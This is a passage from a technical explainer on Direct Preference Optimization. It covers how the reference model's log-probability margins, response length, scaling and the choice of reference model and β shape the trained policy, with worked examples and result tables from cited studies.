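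A popular misconception can give the right answer a negative reference margin. If 60% of answers to a question give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, a calibrated model assigns those probabilities, and Δref for the right answer against the wrong one is log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4.

Wording can produce a larger error even when the model usually answers correctly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, but spreads that probability evenly over 100 phrasings, so each has a probability of 0.9%. The remaining 10% goes to a single wrong sentence. If a pair has one of the correct phrasings as the chosen response and the wrong sentence as the rejected one, Δref is log(0.009/0.1) ≈ −2.4, so the pair is pessimistic. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and can be phrased in far more ways, so the probability of any one response is a poor measure of how often the model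 makes the same point.

On the HH-RLHF test pairs, GPT-2 had a ranking accuracy of 46.0% and Llama 2 7B, a far better language model, had 46.3%. This suggests that ranking accuracy doesn't depend mainly on how well a model predicts text. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses and found no significant gain in ranking accuracy. They found this unsurprising because that training never shows the model how the chosen response compares with the rejected one.

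Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise is the exception. On this dataset, GPT-2 scored 65.9% and Llama 2 7B scored 77.9%, and most of the 7-billion-parameter models exceeded 90% on the per-token average. Likelihood can evidently agree with preference when the preferred response also reads more like the text that models learn from. The audit has to check whether it does on a given dataset. Responses written by other models complicate this check, because the reference model's scores then also reflect an unfamiliar style.

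### Length

In pair A above, the whole margin of −50 comes from the chosen response's 100 extra tokens, at −0.5 nats each, and none of it from differences in wording or content. With that margin, the reference model gives the rejected response about 5 × 10²¹ times the probability of the chosen one.

Chosen responses tend to be slightly longer than rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives average lengths of 79.6 tokens for chosen and 75.7 for rejected responses in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.5 nats per token, these differences lower the average Δref by only about 2 nats in HH-RLHF and 1.4 nats in TL;DR.

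The chosen and rejected replies differ in length far more within individual pairs than they do on average. Lengths in HH-RLHF have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 104 tokens, which at 0.5 nats per token contributes a spread of 52 nats to Δref. Replies to the same prompt probably have somewhat similar lengths, so the true spread should be smaller, but even 26 nats would exceed the 11 nats that a 75% majority contributes at β = 0.1. On this dataset, length therefore shifts Δref by a large amount in both directions but lowers it only slightly on average, so a developer who looked only at the mean would miss most of the effect.

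Length bias in DPO usually refers to the trained policy writing longer answers, the opposite of the reference model's preference for short responses. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on both datasets and found that the policy's answers were about twice as long on average as the answers in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. The reference model's preference cannot by itself explain the longer answers, because the relative margin starts at zero on every pair, whatever the lengths.

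The implicit reward is a likelier source, because it too is a sum over tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an argument by Lu and colleagues that this sum grows with response length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of typical response tokens by 0.02 nats each. A 300-token response gains 6 nats and a 200-token response gains 4, so the relative margin moves 2 nats towards the longer one with no change in how the model scores the content. This shift lowers the loss on pairs whose chosen response is longer and raises it on the others. Because chosen responses are longer slightly more often, the shift can lower the overall loss.

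An audit of the preference data would not show how strongly implicit reward depends on length. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the two on the dataset's responses, but on answers the policy generated, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward. Penalizing length made the answers shorter but did not remove the dependence. *Reward Bias Substitution* counts 11 of the 12 settings in which Park and colleagues used a penalty where length still explained 19–37% of the variance on the policy's own answers.

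A correlation with length is not always an error, either. *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that learns a correction for a named bias, and tests it on MultiPref, a dataset with human annotators. Longer answers in MultiPref are sometimes better, so length has no natural target. Counting every win of the longer response as bias gave an estimate of 0.99, whereas the learned correction settled between 0.69 and 0.81. The length-penalised DPO of Park and colleagues overcorrected on the same data, and the policy's implicit reward came to favour the shorter response. A contribution from length to Δref is therefore a reason to examine a pair more closely, but only the raters' judgements can settle whether the extra text improved the response.

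### Scale

A reference model can also rank every pair correctly and still have margins of the wrong size. Cho makes the point by raising the reference model's distribution over whole responses to a power α and rescaling it to sum to one:

π′ref(y | x) = πref(y | x)^α / C(x)

The constant C(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin, and Δ′ref = α · Δref. With α = 2, every reference margin doubles. Ranking accuracy, the share of pessimistic pairs and the correlation with length difference stay the same. Of the summaries above, only the spread and βΔref change.

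Scaling the reference margin changes the DPO target. On the earlier pair with Δref = −15, β = 0.1 and a 75% majority, doubling the margin lowers the target from −4 to −19 and raises the majority needed for a correct ranking from 82% to 95%. Halving the margin to −7.5 raises the target to +3.5, so the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly. Three reference models that order every pair in the dataset the same way would therefore lead to policies that rank some pairs differently.

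Cho argues that DPO should reach roughly the same solution from all of them, since only the relative ranking of the two responses matters, but that it essentially cannot while a single β multiplies both the policy and reference terms. Changing β solves part of this problem. If β falls to 0.05 when the reference margin doubles to −30, βΔref is still −1.5 and the required majority is still 82%. The target becomes −30 + 22 = −8, which has the same sign as the original −4 but twice the magnitude. Adjusting β can therefore preserve the optimal policy's rankings but not its probabilities.

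The scale of the reference's margins has a meaning under the RLHF objective. Squaring the reference distribution, for example, makes the penalty count each response's reference log-likelihood twice, so unlikely text is penalized more. A developer therefore has a reason to keep the original scale only if they trust the reference model's probabilities and not just its rankings. The rankings are close to chance on several of the datasets above, so large margins there are suspect even when their signs are right.

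Changing the model's sampling temperature does not exactly reproduce Cho's rescaling, because temperature acts on one token at a time. At each step, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and divides them by their sum. That sum depends on the text so far, so the sums for two different responses generally do not cancel when their probabilities are compared.

Changing the temperature can even reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose response X starts with a token of probability 0.6 and continues with one of two equally likely tokens, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Response Y starts with the alternative first token, which has probability 0.4, and continues with the more likely of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses keeps Y ahead and doubles the margin.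 At a temperature of 0.5, however, the first-token probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and the second-token probabilities become 0.5 for X and 0.94 for Y. X then has a probability of about 0.35 and Y about 0.29, so X ranks higher. To test how sensitive the targets are to scale, a developer should multiply the stored values of Δref by a constant instead of changing the temperature.

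## Choosing the reference model

An error in the reference margin passes into the policy in full, so one remedy is to choose a different reference model. The loss needs only a log-likelihood for each response, so almost any model can serve as the reference. The main practical obstacle, according to *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), is that proprietary models such as GPT-4 do not return log-probabilities for text they are given.

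### The starting checkpoint

The reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint from which DPO training starts. This checkpoint is already available, and because the policy begins as a copy of it, every pair starts with a relative margin of zero. This choice fits the theory best when the same checkpoint also generated the responses, as in the original DPO setup.

Public datasets usually come without a matching SFT checkpoint. The responses in HH-RLHF, for example, came from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. For such cases, they recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference, as they did with Pythia 2.8B before running DPO on HH-RLHF.

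Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses addresses a mismatch between the model and the data. When another model wrote the responses, the reference may assign both a low probability, and the gap between their log-probabilities can depend more on style than on quality. Suppose the reference assigns each token a log-probability of −0.5 nats in a familiar style and −0.9 nats in an unfamiliar one. For two 200-token responses, one in each style, that difference alone produces a gap of 80 nats. If one model wrote both responses, fine-tuning makes their shared style familiar to the reference and should shrink such gaps.

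Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on chosen responses hardly changes ranking accuracy. It can also introduce a distortion when different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. For example, a reference fine-tuned on the chosen responses in the Olmo 3 data would learn the style of the larger Qwen3 model that wrote them, and Δref would rise partly because of that style.

A developer can instead keep the checkpoint and replace the responses. For their instruction-tuned models, Pan and colleagues sampled six new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. This also reduced the average length difference between the two responses, as a share of the longer one, from 0.465 in the original pairs to 0.296 and 0.224 in the two resampled sets. Since length contributes so much to Δref, the margins probably shrank too.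 The drawback is that the labels now depend on the reward model.

The usual objection to using the SFT checkpoint as the reference is that it is the model training is meant to improve. Pan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both argue that keeping the policy close to it can limit performance.

### A stronger model

Liu and colleagues tested whether a stronger model makes a better reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, on UltraFeedback. They tried three references for each: its own starting checkpoint, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 prompts with GPT-4's own answers. The scores are win rates, adjusted for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, score 20.55%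 and 34.40%.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Own checkpoint as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

Each figure is the best result over several values of β. Mistral-7B gained 4 points with the related Mistral reference but lost almost a point with the much stronger Llama reference. Tulu-2-7B ended below its starting score with the Mistral reference, and its output degenerated at β = 0.1 or lower.

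Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the model in training, perhaps through a shared architecture or pretraining data. This explanation has good support from the two Mistral models, which come from the same base model. The support from Tulu-2-7B, which comes from Llama 2, is weaker. Its gain from the Llama reference is only 0.7 points, and other researchers report standard deviations of about 0.8 for similar scores on this benchmark. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also use different tokenizers, which makes it less convincing that they are similar enough to explain the gain. DPO can still use the two together, because each model can split the text in its own way and return one total log-probability per response. Liu and colleagues say that the field lacks good tools for measuring similarity between models.

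The change in the best β helps explain what a suitable reference contributes. A 75% majority adds 110 nats to the target at β = 0.01 but only 1.1 nats at β = 1. Mistral-7B did best with a target far from the reference margin when the reference was its own checkpoint, but with a target very close to that margin when the reference was the stronger Mistral model. At β = 1, DPO comes close to copying the reference's margins, and the trained model scored 20.25, just short of the reference's own 20.55. The reference was no larger than the policy, so a developer who wanted that score could have started from the stronger model.

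An outside reference also changes the first steps of training, because the policy no longer starts with a relative margin of zero. For example, suppose the policy starts with a margin of −15 on a pair, and β = 0.1. If the reference margin is +5, the gradient weight starts at σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If it is −40, the weight starts at σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08, and the pair barely affects training even though the policy ranks it wrongly.

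Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that the reference model's earlier preference training mattered more than its size. They trained two Mistral-based 7B models on UltraFeedback and averaged their scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The first model averaged 68.87 with its own checkpoint as the reference, 67.86 with a 70B model, and 70.13 with a 7B model that had already gone through DPO. For the second, the averages were 68.41, 68.90 and 69.72, in the same order. These benchmarks score fixed answers by their log-probability, so they do not measure whether the models wrote better responses.

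### A reference that changes during training

A developer without a suitable outside model can make a better reference from the policy itself. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed TR-DPO, short for Trust Region DPO, which has two update rules:

soft update, after every step: πref ← α · πθ + (1 − α) · πref

hard update, after every τ steps: πref ← πθ

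The soft rule averages the two models' parameters, with α between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a hybrid that averages them only at fixed intervals. It describes the method as a remedy for a stale reference, which makes the KL penalty grow as the policy improves until the penalty dominates the loss. That description fits RLHF better than DPO, whose loss has no separate penalty term. In DPO, the gradient weight w falls as the relative margin grows, and updating the reference raises w again. Gorbatovski and colleagues add that part of the loss's curvature is proportional to w(1 − w), so that part is greatest when w = 1/2 and vanishes as w approaches zero. They hypothesise that this flattening makes it hard for training to reverse a harmful trend, such as a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, and that resetting the reference helps.

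Once the reference moves, the implicit reward no longer measures the policy's total progress. It measures progress since the last update. Suppose training reaches the target exactly before each hard update. On the running example, with Δref = −15, p = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the first target is −4. After the update, −4 becomes the new reference margin and the next target is +7, then +18. In general, after K rounds

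Δθ = Δref + K · log(p/(1−p)) / β

where Δref is the original reference margin. The error in that margin is still there, but the preference term grows until it outweighs it. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05.

Updating the reference model makes the implicit reward margin less calibrated. After two rounds, the margin is still 1.1 against the latest reference, but it is 2.2 against the original one, which overstates the raters' agreement as 90%. Training also has no final target, because each update moves the target further unless raters are evenly split. On an evenly split pair, the updates add nothing and the original error remains.

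Soft updates at every step leave the reference with little influence. If averaging parameters roughly averages margins, and the policy margin rises steadily, the reference margin trails the policy margin by (1 − α)/α times the increase per step. At α = 0.6, which Gorbatovski and colleagues recommend for some tasks, the gap is two thirds of one step's increase. The relative margin therefore stays near zero, every pair keeps a weight near one half, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves. Pan and colleagues similarly argue, more generally, that frequent updates weaken the regularisation and make the weights more uniform.

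Even so, the method did well in tests. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B Base on UltraFeedback and report AlpacaEval 2 scores of 27.3 for soft updates and 27.7 for hard ones, against 18.2 for DPO. For the instruction-tuned version, the scores were 43.5 and 42.8, against 40.3 for DPO. They took the DPO figures from an earlier paper and copied its set-up. Yuan and colleagues later ran both methods themselves and also found improvements, from 24.3 to 31.8 on Llama-3-8B Base but only from 22.6 to 24.9 on the Mistral equivalent. The update rule matters too. With Pythia 6.9B on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred DPO to soft updates in 40.6% of comparisons and soft updates to DPO in 35.0%, with the rest tied. It preferred hard updates to DPO by 39.6% to 37.4%.

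If the exact optimum is the same, a smaller β should do as well as an updated reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this with Pythia 2.8B by varying β and measuring answer quality, as scored by GPT-4, and KL divergence from the SFT model. At low divergence, DPO and TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, were about equal. At high divergence TR-DPO scored better, so lowering β was not enough to match it. Real training stops well before the optimum, and the path it takes evidently affects the result.

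#### Updating between datasets

Kim and colleagues' stepwise DPO (sDPO) amounts to a hard update of the reference model between portions of the data. They split the preference data into chunks, train on one chunk at a time, and use each resulting model as both the reference and the starting policy for the next. They trained the 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR model first on about 12,000 OpenOrca pairs and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. Its average on the four benchmarks was 74.31, against 72.67 for DPO on all the data at once.

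The gain seems to have come from the order of the data rather than from the moving reference. Kim and colleagues had ordered the chunks from easy to hard. When they split the same data at random, the reference still moved, but the average fell to 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO. They say they ranked the datasets by the starting model's reward accuracy. Before training, however, the implicit reward margin is zero on every pair, so they presumably used something closer to ranking accuracy.

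Kim and colleagues' measurements show how much a reference margin can change with training. On the UltraFeedback pairs, the mean Δref was −38.6 for the SFT model, −25.1 after training on OpenOrca alone, and +84.35 after training on UltraFeedback itself. They attribute the last figure to overfitting and warn against adopting open models whose training data is unknown as references. They did not train a policy against the overfitted reference, so the warning is a conjecture.

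#### Restarting with a trained reference

Pan and colleagues deliberately did what Kim and colleagues warn against. Their method, Pre-DPO, trains a policy with DPO or SimPO, then uses the result as the reference while training the original SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. The second run raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by an average of 2.5 points across four models. Extra computation does not explain the gain. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one epoch of DPO scored 36.3, two epochs scored 35.2, and Pre-DPO, which takes as much computation as two epochs, scored 39.3.

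They also split UltraFeedback into halves to test whether the reference should be trained on the same pairs as the policy. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6. Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with a reference trained on the same half and 12.9 with one trained on the other half. On the second half, the scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, in the same order. The differences are small, but they give no sign that training the reference on the same pairs does harm.

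Pre-DPO works mainly by reweighting the pairs. At the start of the second run, the gradient weight on each pair depends on how much the first run changed its margin. With β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 40 nats in the first run starts with a weight of σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and a pair whose margin fell by 20 nats starts at σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model learned in the first run. This helps if the pairs with low weights are mislabelled or too difficult, but it does harm if they cover the mistakes that the raters most needed to correct.

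The final targets often change much less than the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B Base, the best β was 0.005 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. At the exact optimum, a 75% majority would add 220 nats in the first run and another 5.5 in the second. The best β also rose in the second run for two of the other three models, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that β should be larger when the reference is better.

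#### Errors that accumulate

Reusing the latest policy as the reference also carries its mistakes forward. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) studied this in iterative DPO, where the policy generates new responses before each round and the previous round's policy becomes the reference. Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on dialogue prompts, used a reward model to label the pairs, and swapped 10% of the labels at random. The win rate against the SFT model peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

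With unlimited data, random swaps would do little damage. They would turn a 75% majority into a 70% one and reduce the log-odds from 1.1 to 0.85, without changing the sign. But Fu and Xue used 12,000 training examples, few enough for a model to fit some of the wrong labels, and each update then builds those errors into the next reference model. To counter this, they average the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights, and use the average as the reference. Without a term that spreads the weights over several checkpoints, the weights tended to collapse onto one, and the win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

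### Several references at once

Averaging can also combine different reference models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) compares two existing ways of doing this. One of them, Multi-DPO (MDPO), computes the DPO loss against each reference and takes a weighted average of the losses. Its target is the Δθ at which the weighted average of σ(β(Δθ − Δref)) over the references equals p, so it lies between the targets that each reference would set alone.

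Multiple-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO) merges the reference models into one before computing the margin, using a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities they give a response. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest member, so the model that gives a response the lowest probability largely determines the result. Suppose model A gives the chosen and rejected responses log-likelihoods of −100 and −120, and model B gives them −130 and −110. Their margins are +20 and −20. With equal weights, the merged log-likelihoods are about −129.3 for the chosen response, close to B's value, and −119.3 for the rejected response, close to A's, so the merged margin is −10.

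The original weighting scheme for both methods weights each reference in proportion to the absolute value of its margin on the pair. These weights don't depend on the pair's label, because the absolute value is the same whichever response the rater chose. Wu and Echarghaoui are therefore mistaken when they object that the scheme uses the label in training. A more serious flaw is that a reference with a margin of −50 gets five times the weight of one with a margin of +10, no matter how wrong the first reference is.

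Wu and Echarghaoui devised four other schemes for combining reference models, including one that weights each reference by its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. The new schemes beat the original one, which failed numerically on UltraFeedback. On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every combination for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only MDPO with accuracy weights beat the single references, and only slightly.

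Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that one reference is enough and that the choice of reference matters little, because the preference data supply most of the signal. Using one reference is reasonable on this evidence, since extra references add computation and instability for no clear benefit. But the claim that the choice matters little conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, where it changed Mistral-7B's score by almost 5 points. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a very small model for only 100 to 200 steps, and they measured ranking accuracy per token rather than the quality of generated answers. A reference could affect what a model writes without changing its ranking accuracy much.

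### The source of the chosen responses

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, start from the idea that whatever produced the chosen responses is probably a better model than the SFT checkpoint. They call it the winning policy, πw, and call the source of the rejected responses the losing policy, πl. Their objective penalises divergence from πw and also lowers the reward of responses that πl would be likely to write. In the resulting loss, the following quantity takes the place of Δref:

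log [ πw(y⁺ | x) / πl(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ πw(y⁻ | x) / πl(y⁻ | x) ]

The policies behind the chosen and rejected responses aren't available to score text, and in many datasets neither is a single model. But the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which Jang and colleagues estimate by training a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. If the classifier gives a response probability d of being chosen, the estimated ratio is d/(1 − d). For a pair where d is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, the substitute margin is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.2 nats.

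This margin is positive whenever the classifier ranks the pair correctly, and it doesn't have a language model's bias against long responses. It is also tiny compared with the tens or hundreds of nats that ordinary references produce, so the method nearly removes the reference. Jang and colleagues present it as SimPO with a learned margin instead of a fixed one. Unlike a real reference model, the ratio πw/πl does not favor fluent text over nonsense, so the policy has to retain the fluency of its starting checkpoint.

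IRPO's results against DPO are mixed across four combinations of model and data. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than DPO's in three, including Mistral-7B Instruct (28.1 against 25.4), and lower for Mistral-7B Base (12.9 against 15.1). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, IRPO had a higher raw win rate in all four combinations but a lower score in all four after an adjustment for style, so at least part of its raw advantage came from the style of its answers.

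### Pairs that better references still rank wrongly

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much a better reference helps. Using a loss that treats negative reference margins as zero, they replaced the SFT reference for Llama-3-8B Base with a SimPO-trained one. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.3 to 34.7. Since the loss had already removed the effect of negative margins, the improvement must have come from the reference's positive margins.

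They object that the ordinary DPO loss stays the same, so the problem remains wherever the better reference is still pessimistic. The SimPO-trained model is pessimistic on about 45% of UltraFeedback, or some 27,000 pairs. A model fresh from DPO would not be much better. The best Mistral-7B policy that Liu and colleagues trained against its own checkpoint ranked 39.5% of the validation pairs wrongly, and it would be pessimistic on those pairs if it became the next reference.

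## Setting β

β fixes how far beyond the reference margin the target lies. The table shows how many nats majorities of different sizes add, and what follows for two pessimistic pairs.

| β | Nats added by a 60% majority | Nats added by a 75% majority | Nats added by a 90% majority | Target when Δref = −15 and p = 0.75 | Majority needed to rank correctly when Δref = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
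| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | −13.9 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 11 | 22 | −4 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 41 | 110 | 220 | +95 | 62% |

With a small β, a modest majority preference can overturn a strongly negative reference margin. At β = 1, the optimal policy ranks most pairs as the reference model does. An error in the reference margin carries over in full to the optimal policy's margin at every β, but a small β makes it less likely to change the ranking. At β = 0.01 and p = 0.75, reference margins of −15 and +5 give target margins of +95 and +115, so both policies rank the pair correctly.

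The drawback of a small β is that the policy has to move further from the reference model. The three responses in the derivation of the loss had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1.1 and 2.2. The optimal policy produces the highest-reward response with probability 0.375 at β = 1, 0.71 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1, which leaves almost no variety.

β also depends on how noisy the raters are. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, adds a noise scale s to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the preference probability is σ(reward gap / s). The coefficient in the DPO loss is then the weight of the KL penalty divided by s. Preference data cannot separate the two, so halving β can mean either that the developer accepts more divergence or that they think the raters are twice as noisy.

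### A sweep over two models

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B on UltraFeedback at five values of β, with each model's own SFT checkpoint as the reference. The Zephyr and Tulu 2 projects, which released these checkpoints, had both used β = 0.1.

| β | Mistral-7B reward accuracy | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy | Mistral-7B AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu-2-7B ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B AlpacaEval 2 |
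|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 | 68.0% | degenerate output |

Ranking accuracy rose as β fell, as the target formula predicts. On Mistral-7B, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 raised ranking accuracy by 21 points but reward accuracy by only 5. The low-β policies had therefore learned little more about which response raters prefer, and had mostly moved further in the same directions as the β = 0.1 policy, far enough to cancel more of the negative reference margins.

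Answer quality did not track ranking accuracy. The Mistral-7B policy that ranked the most pairs correctly had the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the five, and the Tulu-2-7B policy at the same β produced unusable text. The drop to 12.36 is large enough to matter, unlike the difference between scores of 16.06 and 16.25. Choosing the β with the highest ranking accuracy would have meant setting it too low for both models.

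Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in log-probability between the reference model and the trained policy. Most tokens changed little, but a small group changed a lot, and that group grew as β fell. A drop of 10 nats, which they call notable, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on sums over whole responses. The loss is the same whether a policy gains 110 nats by shifting 300 tokens by 0.37 nats each or 11 tokens by 10 nats each.

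The token that ends a response lost more probability than any other token that appeared at least 100 times. It lost more at smaller β, and the answers became longer. Mistral-7B's average output length rose from 205 before DPO to 359 at β = 0.01. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that smaller β gives longer answers, and suggests that some of the extra movement at low β makes answers longer.

The choice of β can also change which method scores better. ORPO, a preference-training method without a reference model, scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a comparable setting. That is higher than Zephyr's 13.42 at β = 0.1 but lower than the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01.

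### Why a larger β can mean more movement or less

Published advice on β is contradictory. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes a small β as aggressive and a large one as conservative. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, write that a larger β enforces stronger updates and that a smaller one keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They differ because Rho is describing where the policy should end up after training, while He and colleagues are describing the strength of each update.

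The slope of the loss is −β · σ( −β(Δθ − Δref) ). At the start of training, Δθ equals Δref, so the size of the slope is β/2. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the initial slope a tenth as large, and it also makes the target ten times as distant. Kruzhilov confirmed the effect on the initial slope by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Across a 20-fold range of β, the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

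To predict how far a real run gets, Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. The tolerance covers the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) equal to τ and solving gives the relative margin at which training stops:

Δθ − Δref = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 ), for β > 2τ

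If β is 2τ or less, the slope is at or below the tolerance τ from the first step, and the policy hardly moves. As β increases beyond 2τ, the stopping margin rises to a maximum near β = 4.6τ, then falls because the logarithm grows more slowly than β.

Kruzhilov's full sweep on HelpSteer3 has this shape. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fixed peak learning rate. The second column below gives the formula's result with τ = 0.0006, the value Kruzhilov read off the peak. The last column is the measured mean multiplied by β.

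| β | Relative margin from the formula | Mean relative margin measured | KL divergence per token | Mean implicit reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 | 3.7 |

The formula describes a single pair, and the measured averages near and above the peak are mostly about a third of what it gives. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, so the agreement in shape is a consistency check, not an independent test. Still, the measured movement was small at both ends of the sweep and greatest near β = 0.0025. The implicit reward margin can be misleading when comparing values of β, since it was largest at β = 0.3, where the policy had moved least among the runs above the peak.

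In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves the β at which movement peaks and doubles the largest margin that training can reach.

Most developers will never see the left half of this curve because they train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. Multiplying every gradient by β scales the update and the divisor equally, so β cancels. β stops cancelling only when the gradients are small enough for the constant AdamW adds to the divisor, normally 10⁻⁸, to matter. Kruzhilov estimates that this constant halves the first updates at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for one model and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for another. In runs on UltraFeedback with AdamW, the loss stayed near log 2 for every β of 10⁻⁶ or less, while the model trained at β = 0.001 clearly learned.

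Rho's description, that a larger β means less movement, is therefore right under AdamW for a single β between 0.01 and 0.2, which is Kruzhilov's usual range. With SGD and a very small β, a larger β means more movement.

### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the relative margin only through their product. A relative margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and one of 50 nats at β = 0.02 therefore both give a loss of 0.31, although the first policy's margin has moved twice as far from the reference model's.

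Kruzhilov produced such a case with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback by doubling β and halving the learning rate. Under SGD this leaves the product of the two unchanged, and the loss curves nearly coincided. The results after six epochs, averaged over four runs of each configuration, were:

| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
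| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6 | 62.4 |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 78.2 | 79.8 |

The policy with about three times the KL divergence from the reference model was clearly worse. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the judge for both policies, so their AlpacaEval 2 scores are comparable with each other but not with those in the sweep by Liu and colleagues. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed about tenfold in KL divergence. The losses were less close on HH-RLHF, where they differed by up to 0.03, but the policy with the smaller β still had two to three times the KL divergence.

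A developer can therefore use validation loss to pick a checkpoint within one run, as Liu and colleagues did, but not to pick β. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss,

( L − log 2 ) / β

which has the same minimum as the DPO loss but does distinguish the runs. It equals −38 for the policy that moved 100 nats at β = 0.01 and −19 for the one that moved 50 nats at β = 0.02. Training on the rescaled loss also removes the extra factor of β from the gradient, so changing β no longer changes the size of the first steps. Kruzhilov does not claim that it produces better models than ordinary DPO with a well-tuned learning rate, and a comparison over eight pairs of runs found no significant difference. For monitoring alone, one can compute it from the losses that the training code already logs.

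### Single labels and IPO

The targets in the opening table assume that the data reflect the raters' disagreements. With one label per pair, the observed share of raters who prefer the chosen response is 100%, so the log-odds are infinite and so is the pair's target, whatever the value of β. Rho credits this objection to Azar and colleagues, who pointed out that unanimous labels in a finite dataset push the policy's margin up without limit.

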